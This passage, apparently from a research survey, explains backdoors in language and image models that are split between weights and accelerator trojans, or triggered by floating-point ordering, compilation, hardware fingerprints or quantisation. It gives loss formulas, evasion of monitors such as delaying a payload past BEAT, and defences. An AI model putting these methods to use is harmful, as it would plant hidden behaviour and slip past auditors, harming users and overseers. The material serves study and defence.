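Two of the model-level defences tested, the scanners Neural Cleanse and MNTD, never flagged the edited models. But they also missed DFBA, a software-only backdoor used for comparison, so their failure does not show that dividing the backdoor helped. IBD-PSC and TED, which look for suspicious inputs by examining how the model processes them, provide better evidence. They caught DFBA almost perfectly in most settings but did no better than guessing against HAMLOCK.

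Those two tests used the model without the trojan, which classifies marked images correctly, so there was little to detect. With the trojan active, Amgain and colleagues ran only STRIP and BBCaL, which need just the model's inputs and outputs. Both mostly performed about as well as guessing, but they also did badly against DFBA.

Fine-tuning or pruning the model did not remove the backdoor either. The one-neuron version still worked every time, and the three-neuron version worked at least about 90% of the time. Even a defender with real examples of the marked images could not remove it. The software model labels those images correctly, so retraining treats them as ordinary examples and may strengthen the neuron's response.

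According to the design software, the circuits would take up between 71 and 100 square micrometres on an older manufacturing process, adding at most 0.10% to the area of the accelerators studied. They would add 0.01% or less to the power use of a large accelerator, but up to 3.39% to that of the smallest. Amgain and colleagues call the trojan undetectable, but they ran no hardware tests because they considered them impractical. Nobody has manufactured the chip, so the claim is a prediction.

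The trojan can also add trigger conditions that are hard to build into weights. It could activate only when two different patches appear together, which the researchers tested, or count inferences and activate once a car has covered a certain mileage.

### Why a fixed bias cannot produce coherent text

HAMLOCK's payload changes a single choice, but a language model makes a new choice for every token (a word or piece of a word). If the chip always added a large number to the score of "not", the model would write "not" over and over. If it did so only once, the model might continue with a sensible sentence.

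In one task that Amgain and colleagues chose for their attack on language models, the model has to write that it doesn't like whatever subject the user raised. Because the subject depends on the user's prompt, a constant stored in the chip can't supply it.

They considered activation steering, in which the chip would add a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's activations to push it toward a kind of response. The attacker finds the pattern by averaging the difference between activations from texts that show the behaviour and texts that don't. Steering can produce coherent text, but the pattern needs a number for each activation, and Llama-2-7B has 4,096 activations at the point where they applied it. When they kept only the largest half of the numbers, the model refused 81.7% of the requests it was meant to refuse. With 100 numbers, it refused 26.5%. Storing thousands of numbers would make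 the trojan much larger.

### Reading the order of a few activations

Triggers are also harder for the backdoor to detect in language than in images. Unlike a patch in a picture, which can stay in one place, a word can appear anywhere in a prompt, and its activations depend on the words around it. Amgain and colleagues tried HAMLOCK's method of making one neuron unusually active. When they edited the model gently, the neuron signalled only 79% of triggers. A stronger edit raised this to 98%, but a monitor that looks for unusual activations then caught 87.5% of the triggered inputs, compared with 4.5% after the gentle edit.

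Their solution was to have the trojan compare activations with one another. For several chosen pairs, it checks whether one activation is larger than the other, and it acts only if every comparison gives the required result, so no activation has to be unusual.

Suppose a toy model has four activations, a, b, c and d, and the trojan checks whether a > b, c > d and b > d. The invented values below show how the trojan could respond to four words.

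| Word | a | b | c | d | a > b | c > d | b > d | Trojan acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | no | yes | yes | no |
| weather | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | yes | no | no | no |
| bank | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | yes | yes | no | no |
| trigger word | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

None of the trigger word's values is the highest or lowest in its column, so a monitor that looked for extreme values would not flag the word. If later processing doubled all four numbers, their order would stay the same.

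Three comparisons are too few. If every order of the four numbers were equally likely, one word in eight would pass by chance, and a prompt of 20 words would set off the trojan about 93% of the time. Amgain and colleagues allow up to eight comparisons and choose ones that reject different ordinary words. They also edit the weights of one layer to widen the gaps between the compared numbers. In the toy example, "bank" fails only because b is 0.1 below d, a narrow margin. The smallest change that would widen this gap to 0.2 is to lower b by 0.05 and raise d by 0.05.

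The finished detectors used about six to eight comparisons. On held-out test prompts, they responded to 98% to 100% of those with the trigger and 0.7% to 1.7% of those without it.

### A key from the chip and a response from the weights

Once the trojan detects the trigger, it acts at a single token, where it overwrites five or ten of the thousands of intermediate values in each of two or three later layers. Amgain and colleagues call the combination of new values a key. Each value is higher than any they saw at that position in a small sample of clean text, so ordinary text is very unlikely to produce the whole key.

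The key only triggers the desired response, which the attacker builds into the model by editing its weights. The edited model responds as usual when random values appear in the same positions. The trojan changes no other activations, so the model can still use the user's question to fill in the right subject. A key of ten values per layer produced 100% refusals in the same test where 100 numbers of a steering pattern produced 26.5%.

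The model file therefore contains the malicious response, but no known input leads to it. A scanner that only feeds text to the model would have to find a prompt that produces the key. A scanner that wrote unusual values directly into the activations might be more likely to trigger the response, but it would have to find the right few positions among thousands.

It is less certain that the altered chip is harmless with other models. When Amgain and colleagues left out the weight edit that sharpens the detector, all the comparisons held at some point in every ordinary prompt to Qwen2.5-3B. A chip built to attack an edited Qwen model would therefore probably write its key into an unedited one in nearly every conversation. The effect may well be negligible, because the key changes very few values and should have no special effect on weights that the attacker hasn't prepared. But neither paper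 reports testing a different model on the altered chip. An owner could also find the changes without knowing the trigger, by comparing the chip's activations with those of an unaltered chip.

### Triggers that the model generates itself

A language model handles a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the user's whole prompt. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer one token at a time and reads back each token it has written. According to *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference*, large matrix multiplications dominate prefill, while memory traffic often limits decode.

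The accelerator has a signal that shows whether it is processing the prompt or generating output. The trojan can use this signal to ignore the trigger in prompts and act only when the model writes the trigger itself. In Amgain and colleagues' example, a user asks for a recommendation of an AI assistant, the model starts to name OpenAI, and the name activates the payload. The prompt contains nothing suspicious, so filtering prompts can't help. A backdoor held only in the weights can't easily be limited to triggers the model writes, because the same text can produce the same activations whether the user or the model wrote it.

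Amgain and colleagues tested self-generated triggers only on the task in which the model refuses harmless requests. The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time with Qwen2.5-3B and 99.9% with Llama-2-7B, compared with 6.4% and 0% without the trojan. It also raised Qwen's refusal rate on requests that should not have triggered the attack from 10.4% to 17.4%, which an owner who knew the usual rate might notice.

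A harder test used prompts about OpenAI and closely related companies. The attack succeeded 76% of the time and never activated on prompts about the related companies. Concept-ROT, a software-only backdoor that responds to the subject of a prompt, succeeded 78% of the time but also activated on 70% of the prompts about related companies.

### How well the attack worked

The main experiments used three models small enough to run on edge devices such as phones and cars: GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion weights), Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (about 3 billion) and Llama-2-7B-Chat (nearly 7 billion). In the sentiment task, the model had to express dislike of the user's subject. In the refusal task, it had to turn down harmless requests. In the jailbreak task, it had to comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse, and a second model judged whether the answer as a whole was harmful. The researchers tested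 GPT-2-XL only on sentiment, and compared their results with those of BadEdit, a backdoor made entirely of weight edits.

| Task | Model | Trigger, no trojan | Trigger and trojan | BadEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-2-XL | 3.4% | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| Sentiment | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5% | 96.7% | 81.8% |
| Sentiment | Llama-2-7B | 1.2% | 90.1% | 98.6% |
| Refusal | Qwen2.5-3B | 3.3% | 99.9% | 97.0% |
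| Refusal | Llama-2-7B | 9.4% | 99.7% | 94.8% |
| Jailbreak | Qwen2.5-3B | 3.1% | 82.4% | 66.9% |
| Jailbreak | Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 82.0% | 64.8% |

The highest success rate with triggers in prompts is 99.5% in the paper's abstract and 99.92% in its detailed results, a minor difference. Without the trojan, the edited models behaved almost like clean ones even when the prompt contained the trigger.

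Ordinary performance barely changed. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within 0.8 points of those of the clean models, and GPT-2-XL lost about 0.1 points on a reading test. But a multiple-choice test can miss other changes. On the altered chip, Qwen refused 5.1% of harmless requests without the trigger, up from 1.7%.

The attack also worked on two larger models. Its success rate ranged from 78.2% to 96.0% on Llama-2-70B-Chat. On DeepSeek-MoE-16B-Chat, which uses only some of its weights for each token, it ranged from 69.2% on jailbreaks to 93.0% on refusals.

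### What the defences missed

Two model-level defences show most clearly how a divided backdoor can escape them. The first is a scanner called Trigger in the Haystack. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner gets a model to produce fragments of these examples and searches them for possible triggers. It then checks whether each candidate draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, makes the output unusually predictable, and still works when slightly garbled.

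The scanner never recovered the divided backdoor's trigger. Amgain and colleagues convincingly attribute this to the missing link between trigger and response in the model file, but the scanner also struggles with some ordinary backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the scanner's first step on a software-only backdoor connected with Harry Potter, and only one of 512 sampled texts was related to it. Microsoft itself warns that the scanner can miss some backdoors and works best when the response is fixed.

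WeightWatch provides stronger evidence. This method, from Zhong and Raghunathan's *Watch the Weights* (2025), subtracts a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version, finds the main directions in which the weights changed, and flags activations that point unusually far along those directions. In their own tests on ordinary backdoors, it flagged 93% to 100% of triggered uses, with a false alarm rate below 1%. It did no better than guessing against the divided backdoor, although it caught every triggered use of BadEdit in the same experiment.

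| Defence | What it does | Divided backdoor | BadEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haystack | Searches the model for triggers | Found no trigger | No comparison |
| WeightWatch | Checks activations against weight changes | Caught 3–14%, with similar false alarms | Caught 100% |
| LCF | Checks how activations change between layers | About as good as guessing | Caught 84–100%, but 9% on GPT-2-XL |
| CROW | Retrains the model | Still worked 84–96% of the time | No comparison |
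| ConfGuard and DualSentinel | Look for unusually confident output | Caught at most 33% | Caught at most 30% |
| BAIT and ICLScan | Question the model to find a backdoor | Never flagged it | No comparison |
| BEAT | Checks the first words for a missing refusal | Caught 93–97%, or 5–12% with a delay | Caught 100% |

The results for BEAT are the most useful to a defender. BEAT applies only to jailbreaks and compares the start of an answer with the refusal a safe model would give. On a system with the trojan active, it caught nearly all attacks when the payload began with the first token. Amgain and colleagues evaded it by delaying the payload for 32 tokens, so that the answer began as a normal refusal. They describe the whole attack as evading defences without being tailored to any of them, but this delay was clearly a response to how BEAT works.

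WeightWatch and LCF, on the other hand, ran on the edited model without the trojan. This is a fair test of whether they can vet a model before deployment, and both failed. It doesn't show how they would do on the finished device, where the key pushes the activations in a direction created by the attacker's weight edits. WeightWatch is designed to detect that kind of push. Swarup Bhunia, who worked on both attacks, told Help Net Security in *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* that tracking a model's internal behaviour at runtime "can be very effective" against backdoors. The owner would still have to trust the activations that the chip reports. Running the same prompts on independent hardware would avoid that problem, but it would expose the malicious answer only if the prompts included the trigger.

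### What ran on a circuit

Amgain and colleagues measured the success rates for the language models by imitating the trojan in software, changing the activations while an ordinary copy of the model ran, rather than by using a tampered chip. They tested the circuit separately by adding it to an open-source design that runs a language model of only 260,000 weights, whereas GPT-2-XL is nearly 6,000 times as large.

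Amgain and colleagues checked this design in a logic simulator, a program that calculates how a circuit's signals change from one clock tick to the next. In the published example, the trojan replaced two intermediate values at the right moment and left the others unchanged. This confirms that the circuit can detect a pattern and write a key within the same token. It does not show, as they acknowledge, that the trojan in a real chip would make a language model give the attacker's response. FINN-Tro, the cruder trojan that Ahmed and colleagues built into an image accelerator, did run on a physical board.

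The hardware overhead figures come from design software for an AMD chip. The trojan added six flip-flops (one-bit storage cells) and four lookup tables (small blocks that each perform a simple logic function) to a design with 232,998 lookup tables. Estimated total power rose from 10.294 to 10.301 watts, or 0.07%. The chip draws most of that total even when its circuits are idle. The power that depends on activity rose by 0.9%.

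The figure of four lookup tables looks too low. Comparing two 32-bit numbers takes 64 input bits and each table accepts six, so even one comparison needs more than four tables unless the software saved some elsewhere. The utilisation percentages published with the figure imply an increase of a few hundred tables. That would still be less than 0.2% of the design, and the circuit should grow little with model size because the number of comparisons stays small. Amgain and colleagues also argue that tools for searching circuit designs would miss the trojan, since each comparison looks like ordinary, frequently used logic. They did not measure a physical chip's power use or radiation, so nobody knows whether such measurements would reveal it.

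### Who could use a divided backdoor

The attacker needs access to both the weights and the chip design, and must keep the two matched. A supplier that sells a model and an accelerator as one product has this access, as does a manufacturer that adapts a customer's model to a custom chip. A company that makes general-purpose GPUs usually doesn't, because it does not edit the models its customers run. On accelerators that run several models, HAMLOCK also relies on the attacker's compiler to send the edited neurons to the infected parts of the chip.

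A supplier with this much control could plant an ordinary backdoor in the weights with far less effort. Dividing the backdoor between the model and the chip makes sense only if the customer or someone else will scan the model and compare its behaviour on trusted hardware. Switching to a different model would disable the divided backdoor, as it would the traffic-sign trojan.

### How close this comes to a hidden goal

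The refusal attack is a fixed response to a trigger, like the misread stop sign. The sentiment attack is slightly more flexible, because the model fits the user's subject into a set phrase. The jailbreak is more flexible still, because after the chip acts at one token, the model uses its own knowledge to answer whatever harmful request the user made. The user still chooses the request, so the model has no purpose of its own.

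Self-generated triggers come closest to producing a lasting bias. If a trojan made an assistant refuse to continue whenever it was about to name a certain company, the assistant would rarely recommend that company, however the user phrased the question. But the trojan responds to the activations for the name. It would probably do nothing if the model described the company without naming it, so it is still a simple rule whose effects look like a preference.

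Storing the response in the weights removes one limit on how complex the backdoor's behaviour can be. In the traffic-sign attack, the trojan's memory limited how many weights the attacker could replace. With a divided backdoor, the chip has to store the same few numbers whether they unlock one sentence or much more complex behaviour. An attacker could in principle train a model to favour a politician in many ways, as in the experiments by Lamerton and Roger, and make that behaviour depend on the key.

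That would be much harder than anything Amgain and colleagues attempted. They fitted their edits to fewer than 50 examples, far fewer than the secret loyalty needed. Larger changes to the weights would probably be easier for WeightWatch and similar tools to detect. The trojan also supplies its key at only one token in each answer, so it would have to supply the key repeatedly, or the model would have to keep pursuing the aim after that token.

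## Models that give different answers on different hardware

A divided backdoor still depends on a tampered chip, but an attacker can also use untampered ones. Different types of chip give slightly different results for the same model, and a carefully prepared model file can turn that difference into a trigger. The attacker doesn't need access to the hardware supply chain and only has to publish a model that other people download and run.

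### Why the order of additions changes a sum

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it gets 100.4, rounds that to 100, adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Both orders are valid, but rounding can make (a + b) + c differ from a + (b + c).

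Real chips keep more digits, about seven in the common 32-bit format, so the differences are much smaller. But a neural network adds up thousands of products at a time. An accelerator splits such a sum into blocks, sums the blocks in parallel and combines the subtotals. The best block size depends on the chip. Nvidia warns in the documentation for one of its summing routines that results may therefore differ between GPU generations, although repeated runs on the same GPU agree.

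Möller and colleagues took a 100 by 100 grid in which every number was 0.01, squared each number and added the squares. The total should be exactly 1, but an Nvidia A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905. The results differed because Nvidia's software used a different multiplication routine on each chip, and the routines grouped the additions differently.

The order can also change on a single machine. A server usually processes several users' requests together as a batch, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch affects how the chip splits its sums. The company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), found that this effect is the main reason language-model services answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. In f(x; h), h therefore has to cover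 the compiled program, the number format and the current batch as well as the chip.

These differences rarely change a model's answer by accident. Chen and colleagues ran 100 test images through three classifiers before and after compilation, using three compilers on two kinds of hardware. In every setting, the scores differed by less than 0.000001 and the predicted labels matched.

### Moving a tie next to one image

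Möller and colleagues imagine a company that develops a model on small machines and runs it on larger ones. An attacker wants the model to classify one chosen image correctly on the small machines and wrongly on the larger ones. If investigators later test the image on a development machine, they will see the right answer.

Ordinary training can't produce this directly. It works by calculating how a small change in each weight would change the output, and rounding errors jump about too erratically for such a calculation. The attack therefore has two steps. In the first, the attacker treats the model as if it ran on one device only and adjusts the weights to minimise

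L = α·L_diff + β·L_class + γ·L_reg

L_diff = highest score − second-highest score

L_class = max(highest score among the wrong classes − score of the correct class, 0)

L_reg = ‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first term makes the top two scores for the chosen image nearly equal. The second is zero as long as the correct class is ahead and grows if a wrong class overtakes it, so the image keeps its correct label on the first device. The third measures how far the weights θ have moved from the original weights θ̄, which discourages changes that would affect other images. The factors α, β and γ set the balance between the terms. Möller and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 and γ at 10,000 and adjusted α as they went.

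Suppose an image of a stop sign ends up with a score of 7.000002 for "stop" and 7.000001 for "right of way". A second chip that shifts each score by a few millionths may well reverse their order, but the same shift would not change the answer for an ordinary image, whose top scores are far apart.

Often the two devices still agree at this point, so the second step searches for a version of the model on which they disagree. The attacker makes 256 variants. In half of them, the attacker reorders the neurons in a layer and rearranges the next layer to match. This changes the order of the additions, which would not affect the output if the arithmetic were exact. In the other half, the attacker flips five bits in the stored weights before publishing the file. The attacker runs the variants on both devices, discards any that keep less than 95% of the original performance, and returns to the first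 step if none of the rest makes the devices disagree. Six rounds were enough to find a variant that did.

Möller and colleagues tested five GPU set-ups: an H100, an A100, an A100 divided by a virtualisation feature, an A40 and an older Quadro RTX 6000. They attacked three image classifiers (ResNet-18, EfficientNetV2-S and a vision transformer), using 100 randomly chosen images for each pair of devices. They report a success rate above 94% for every pair except the two A100 set-ups running ResNet-18, whose outputs were identical to the last bit, leaving no difference to exploit. However, attacks on the vision transformer averaged 94% on three of the devices in 32-bit arithmetic, which implies that some of its pairs fell a little lower. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

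The first step, creating the near tie, was enough by itself in 56% of attempts on the vision transformer. Reordering neurons raised this to 90%, flipping bits to 94%, and both together to 96%. Möller and colleagues also traced where the devices diverged by starting a calculation on one chip and finishing it on another. In the vision transformer the first layer usually contributed most, while in the other two models many small differences accumulated. The source of the divergence hardly mattered for the attack, since small differences in later layers were enough even on pairs of chips whose first layers agreed exactly.

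An attacker can also target one device among many. In most combinations, at least 90% of attempts produced a model that failed on the chosen GPU and on none of the others, though the rate was 64% to 69% for the vision transformer on three of the GPUs. The success rate stayed above 50% for up to four images in one model, but the attack became ineffective with more, because each image needs its own near tie and the adjustments interfere with one another.

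| Defence | Backdoors that still worked |
|---|---|
| Add noise to the input | Most, up to about 1,000 units in the last digit; few beyond that |
| Change the batch size | Nearly all, about half, about 20% or almost none, depending on the set-up |
| Switch a 32-bit model to mixed precision | About 25% (vision transformer), 20% (EfficientNet), 10% (ResNet) |
| Fine-tune for one step | 5.98% (vision transformer), 0.34% (ResNet), none (EfficientNet) |
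| Fine-tune for three steps | 0.62% (vision transformer), 0.22% (ResNet), none (EfficientNet) |

Fine-tuning is clearly the best of these, and one step takes very little compute. The noise result also shows that the attack is even narrower than the sticker on the stop sign, because it is a fixed response to a single input. For a 32-bit value near 1, a thousand units in the last digit come to about 0.0001, much less than one brightness level in an ordinary digital photograph. A car's camera never records a sign that precisely twice, so the method suits an image file that the attacker can submit unchanged.

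### Backdoors that appear during compilation

Chen and colleagues built a backdoor that stays inactive until the victim compiles the model. It uses the same kind of rounding difference but works on any image that carries the trigger.

In a small example from the paper, a model computes ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0, and the compiler replaces this with 0.1x + 0.2. The two formulas are mathematically equal, but they round differently.

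To exploit this, Chen and colleagues split the network at its first activation function, a step that turns negative numbers into zero. They design a trigger patch that pushes some values in the first part above anything that clean images produce, and to about the same level on every image. They then look for a threshold between the value an image with the patch produces before compilation and the slightly higher value it produces afterwards, and subtract that threshold just before the activation function.

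In an invented example, a marked image gives 5.0000001 before compilation and 5.0000003 after it. Subtracting a threshold of 5.0000002 leaves a negative number in the first case and a positive one in the second. The activation function turns the negative number into zero, so the difference in the last digit switches the output from off to on.

Finally, Chen and colleagues fine-tune the second part of the network on clean and marked images, each before and after compilation. They train it to give the attacker's answer only for marked images after compilation, and the correct answer in the other three cases.

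They tested six image models with the Torch compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime, on a CPU and a GPU. The paper's headline success rate is 100%, while its detailed results range from 96.6% to 100%. On clean images, the original and compiled versions agreed at least 99.9% of the time. The method also succeeded 99% of the time on two text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa. An attacker can also target one combination of compiler and hardware. A model prepared for the Torch compiler on a GPU misread 99.79% of marked images on that combination and about 11% on each of the other five, which is close to chance for ten classes.

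Fine-tuning was less effective against the compiler backdoor than against the single-image attack. It cut the backdoor's success rate to between 5% and 24% on three models, compared with 1% to 10% for clean models. This makes sense because the single-image attack relies on a near tie, which a few small weight changes can easily break, while the compiler backdoor involves a threshold and a retrained network.

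Chen and colleagues also looked for triggers that nobody had planted. They took 100 of the most downloaded image models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and adjusted photographs until a model's top two scores nearly tied. If compilation changed the label, they kept replacing the less important pixels with random values as long as the label still changed at least 80% of the time. This produced a working trigger for 31 of the 100 models. The term "natural backdoor" overstates the finding, because the triggers are large and someone has to search for them with full access to the model. Still, the results show that compiling a model that nobody has tampered with can change its answers in a way that someone could exploit.

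### Language models that respond to the machine they run on

A near tie is much less useful against a language model, which makes hundreds of choices per answer. In *FloatDoor*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) found a way to make the machine itself the trigger, whatever the prompt. They first compared the internal activations of the language model Qwen3-4B on 23 platforms, including Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs, Apple computers and server processors from several makers. On average over their prompts, small numerical differences in the activations distinguished every pair of platforms except two, one of Intel processors and one of AMD processors.

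The attack turns this fingerprint into a clear signal. The attacker leaves the first layers of the model unchanged, because altering them would alter the fingerprint. A first adapter in the middle layers then magnifies the difference between two platforms at one position in the text, just where the model's answer begins. Its main loss term is

max(0, m − ⟨w, h(x; A) − h(x; B)⟩)

Here h(x; A) and h(x; B) are the activations for prompt x on platforms A and B, and w is a direction trained with the adapter. The loss falls to zero once the activations on the two platforms differ by at least m along w. Two other terms stop the activations from simply growing and keep the model's answers close to the original ones. The attacker trains a second adapter, in the later layers, to give one kind of answer when the signal points to platform A and another when it points to B. The attacker then merges both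 adapters into the weights and publishes a model that looks ordinary.

As a first test, Loose and colleagues had the model begin each answer with an invisible character that identified the platform. The character was correct 99% of the time when the two platforms were an H200 and an A100, and 92% of the time when they were an H200 and the closely related H100.

In a second test, with a more harmful payload, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to write insecure code on an A100 and safe code on an H200, then gave it programming tasks on which models often make security mistakes. On the A100, 49.0% of its programs had a vulnerability, compared with 15.7% on the H200 and 11.8% with only the first adapter. Scores on two general tests changed by less than two percentage points. An auditor using H200s would have seen a vulnerability rate only slightly higher than the original model's, while customers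 using A100s would have received about three times as many insecure programs as the auditor saw.

The signal is fragile, though. Either running the model in 32-bit arithmetic or deleting the smallest 10% of its weights cut how often both machines produced the right invisible character from 100% to below 1%, with almost no effect on the model's general ability. Loose and colleagues tested these defences only on the invisible character, and they concede that an attacker might be able to prepare for them. They also fixed the batch size at one. On a busy server the batch size varies, which changes the rounding the trigger relies on, so it is unclear how well the attack would work in a commercial service.

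Changing the arithmetic after the attacker has tuned the model to it seems to break these attacks. The single-image backdoors that Möller and colleagues built for 32-bit arithmetic worked very well in that format, but mostly failed when the researchers switched the finished model to another format. Using 32-bit arithmetic is therefore not a general cure.

### Backdoors that rounding the weights switches on

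Many devices don't have enough memory to run a large model at full precision, so their owners quantise it, storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 or 32. This changes the numbers far more than reordering a sum does, which gives the attacker a much more reliable trigger.

The attack relies on the fact that many different weights round to the same value. If the steps are 0.1 apart, then 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, describe the usual method, which builds on work from 2024. The attacker first trains a malicious model. For each weight, they then work out the interval from L to U that rounds to the same value. Finally, they retrain the model on clean data and push any weight that leaves its interval back to the nearest edge:

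w ← clip(w − η·∇ℓ, L, U)

Here ∇ℓ is the direction in which the error on the clean data grows, and η is the size of each step. The attacker has trained the resulting model to behave well at full precision. When the owner rounds its weights, each one takes the same value it would have taken if the malicious model had been rounded.

Dardini and colleagues tested this attack on two models that translate military messages from English into Ukrainian. At full precision, neither model swapped "friendly" and "hostile". When rounded to 4 bits, one swapped 82% of these terms and the other 85%. The messages were synthetic. The attack also lowered the full-precision models' scores on a standard measure of translation quality by 5 to 6 points, which a careful buyer might notice.

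The trigger also depends on the rounding method. One translation model prepared for 8-bit rounding swapped 84% of the terms in that format, 46% in a 4-bit format called NF4 and 5% in two other 4-bit formats. The attack may therefore fail if the attacker guesses the victim's rounding method wrongly.

*AGENTQ* (Liu and Yan, 2026) dealt with this by keeping each weight within the intervals of three formats at once. Its targets were agents, language models that call other programs to carry out tasks. Applying the earlier method unchanged made the rounded agents useless, because they produced about five program calls where one was needed. Liu and Yan therefore confined the malicious training to roughly the first two-thirds of the layers. Across six models and three tasks, the backdoor never worked at full precision and worked 76% to 100% of the time in whichever format was most effective. In one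 test, a rounded agent copied a private account value into an outgoing bank transaction in all 20 attempts.

A rounding method called GPTQ stopped the attack completely in a small test, because it adjusts each weight to compensate for errors in its neighbours. The attack still succeeded 87% of the time with AWQ, which rounds each weight separately.

The attacker may not need to supply the whole model. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put the backdoor in an adapter for a base model that the victim already trusts. They trained the adapter to respond to the changes that rounding makes in the base model, using several rounding methods so that it would also work with settings they hadn't tried. In one example, a content filter blocks requests about a forbidden subject at full precision but lets them through once the owner rounds the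 base model.

Defenders have also made progress. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) uses ordinary prompts to compare what each layer computes before and after rounding. It finds the main directions in which the results differ and adds a small correction that restores the original calculation along those directions. The table shows how often ACL, a recent attack, succeeded against three small language models.

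| Model | Behaviour | Full precision | After rounding | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Inserts the attacker's content | 0% | 76.4% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Refuses harmless requests | 3.3% | 33.6% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Complies with harmful requests | 14.9% | 88.2% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Inserts the attacker's content | 0% | 99.3% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Refuses harmless requests | 0.5% | 100% | 0.2% |
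| Gemma-2-2B | Complies with harmful requests | 0% | 91.7% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Inserts the attacker's content | 0% | 54.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Refuses harmless requests | 0% | 95.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Complies with harmful requests | 5.1% | 91.1% | 1.1% |

A smaller version of the correction needs about 3.2% more memory and works nearly as well. Adding random noise to the weights also stopped most of these attacks, but with a tenth of the effective amount, Gemma-2-2B still complied with 43% of harmful requests. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't easily tell how much noise to add. The correction doesn't require that choice, but it assumes that the full-precision model is harmless, so an ordinary backdoor that already works at full precision would survive it.

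Rounding attacks could also hide more complex behaviour, because the rounded model is a complete malicious model and the attacker isn't limited to a few replacement weights or a key at one token. Dardini and colleagues trained two small models whose summaries of political texts shifted to the right by 0.22 to 0.33, on a scale from 0 to 1, after rounding. The size of this shift is uncertain, because the researchers had pushed the full-precision models to the left and used another model to judge the results. This is a leaning rather than a fixed response to a trigger, as is the behaviour of the content filter that is more lenient on one subject. The method wouldn't prevent an attacker from starting with a model that pursues an aim across many situations, but nobody has shown this.

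### Testing on a different machine

When a model is deployed with a different number format, compiled program or chip from the ones it was tested with, a clean test result is still good evidence against ordinary mistakes, because the two versions nearly always agree if nobody has interfered. An attacker, however, would have chosen a model whose two versions disagree, so the same result is only weak evidence that there was no attack.

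Testing the deployed version is the obvious remedy, and it works well for behaviour that shows up on many inputs. A routine security test on an A100 would probably have exposed the model that wrote insecure code, because nearly half its programs were vulnerable. Testing works badly when the backdoor also needs a trigger phrase or a particular image.

Li and colleagues propose running an adapter on both the full-precision and the rounded base model, comparing the decisions with the correct answers, and repeating this whenever the settings change. Liu and Yan recommend the same kind of comparison for agents, combined with a search for triggers. Inspecting the weights didn't help them, because the statistics they measured matched those of a clean model to three or four significant figures.

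Owners can also change the model before using it. One step of fine-tuning removed nearly all the single-image backdoors, and light pruning erased the platform signal. But Li and colleagues found that pruning left most of their adapter attack intact, so no single change stops every attack.

### What identical arithmetic would cost

If every device added numbers in the same order and rounded them the same way, the single-image and platform-triggered attacks would have no differences to exploit. This consistency would also help people who check a chip's results against another machine, who now have to tolerate small disagreements.

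Nvidia already offers a setting in its CUDA libraries that makes sums identical on different GPUs, but large sums on an H200 take 20% to 30% longer with it. The setting covers only sums of long lists of numbers, while language models spend most of their time on matrix multiplications. The fastest way to divide up a matrix multiplication differs between generations of chips, so making them all add numbers in the same order would slow down at least some of them.

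Making one machine's answers repeatable is easier. Thinking Machines Lab wrote routines whose results don't depend on the batch size. According to a forum summary of its *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a task that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with these routines, about 60% longer. LMSYS has since built on them in SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues object that such routines slow down every request, including those that don't need repeatable answers, and that the alternative, processing requests without flexible batches, severely reduces the number a server can handle. Neither approach makes an A100 and an H100 give the same answers. Repeatable answers on each machine could even help an attacker by making the platform's fingerprint steadier.

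Preventing compiler backdoors would require a further restriction, because the compiler rewrites the formulas. The compiler would have to give up any shortcut that changes the rounding, and so lose some of the speed that models are compiled to gain. Identical arithmetic would not stop backdoors activated by quantisation, because the rounded file contains different weights from the one the auditor tested, and every device would compute the same malicious answers from it. Rounding the model first and testing the file that will run is easier and protects better against these backdoors.

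## Changing a model in memory through bit flips and firmware

Testing the exact file on the exact machine that will run it checks the weights only as they were during the test. A server loads a model into memory once and then answers many requests from that copy. If someone changes the copy, the file on disk still matches its hash and the chip still does its arithmetic correctly, but the model's answers change. In the notation used earlier, an honest chip h computes f(x, θ + δ; h), where δ is the change to the weights in memory. The altered weights stay in memory, where other programs may be able to read and check them, unlike weights that a malicious circuit swaps inside the accelerator.

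An attacker can change a model in memory by electrically disturbing the memory cells or by taking over a component that already has permission to write to the memory. The first method requires only an ordinary program running on the same machine.

### Why reading one row of memory can change another

Computer memory holds each bit as an electric charge in its own cell, with the cells laid out in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every row many times a second. Reading a number switches on the whole row that contains it, which makes cells in neighbouring rows leak slightly faster. If a program reads the same rows often enough before the next refresh, a nearby cell can lose so much charge that its bit flips.

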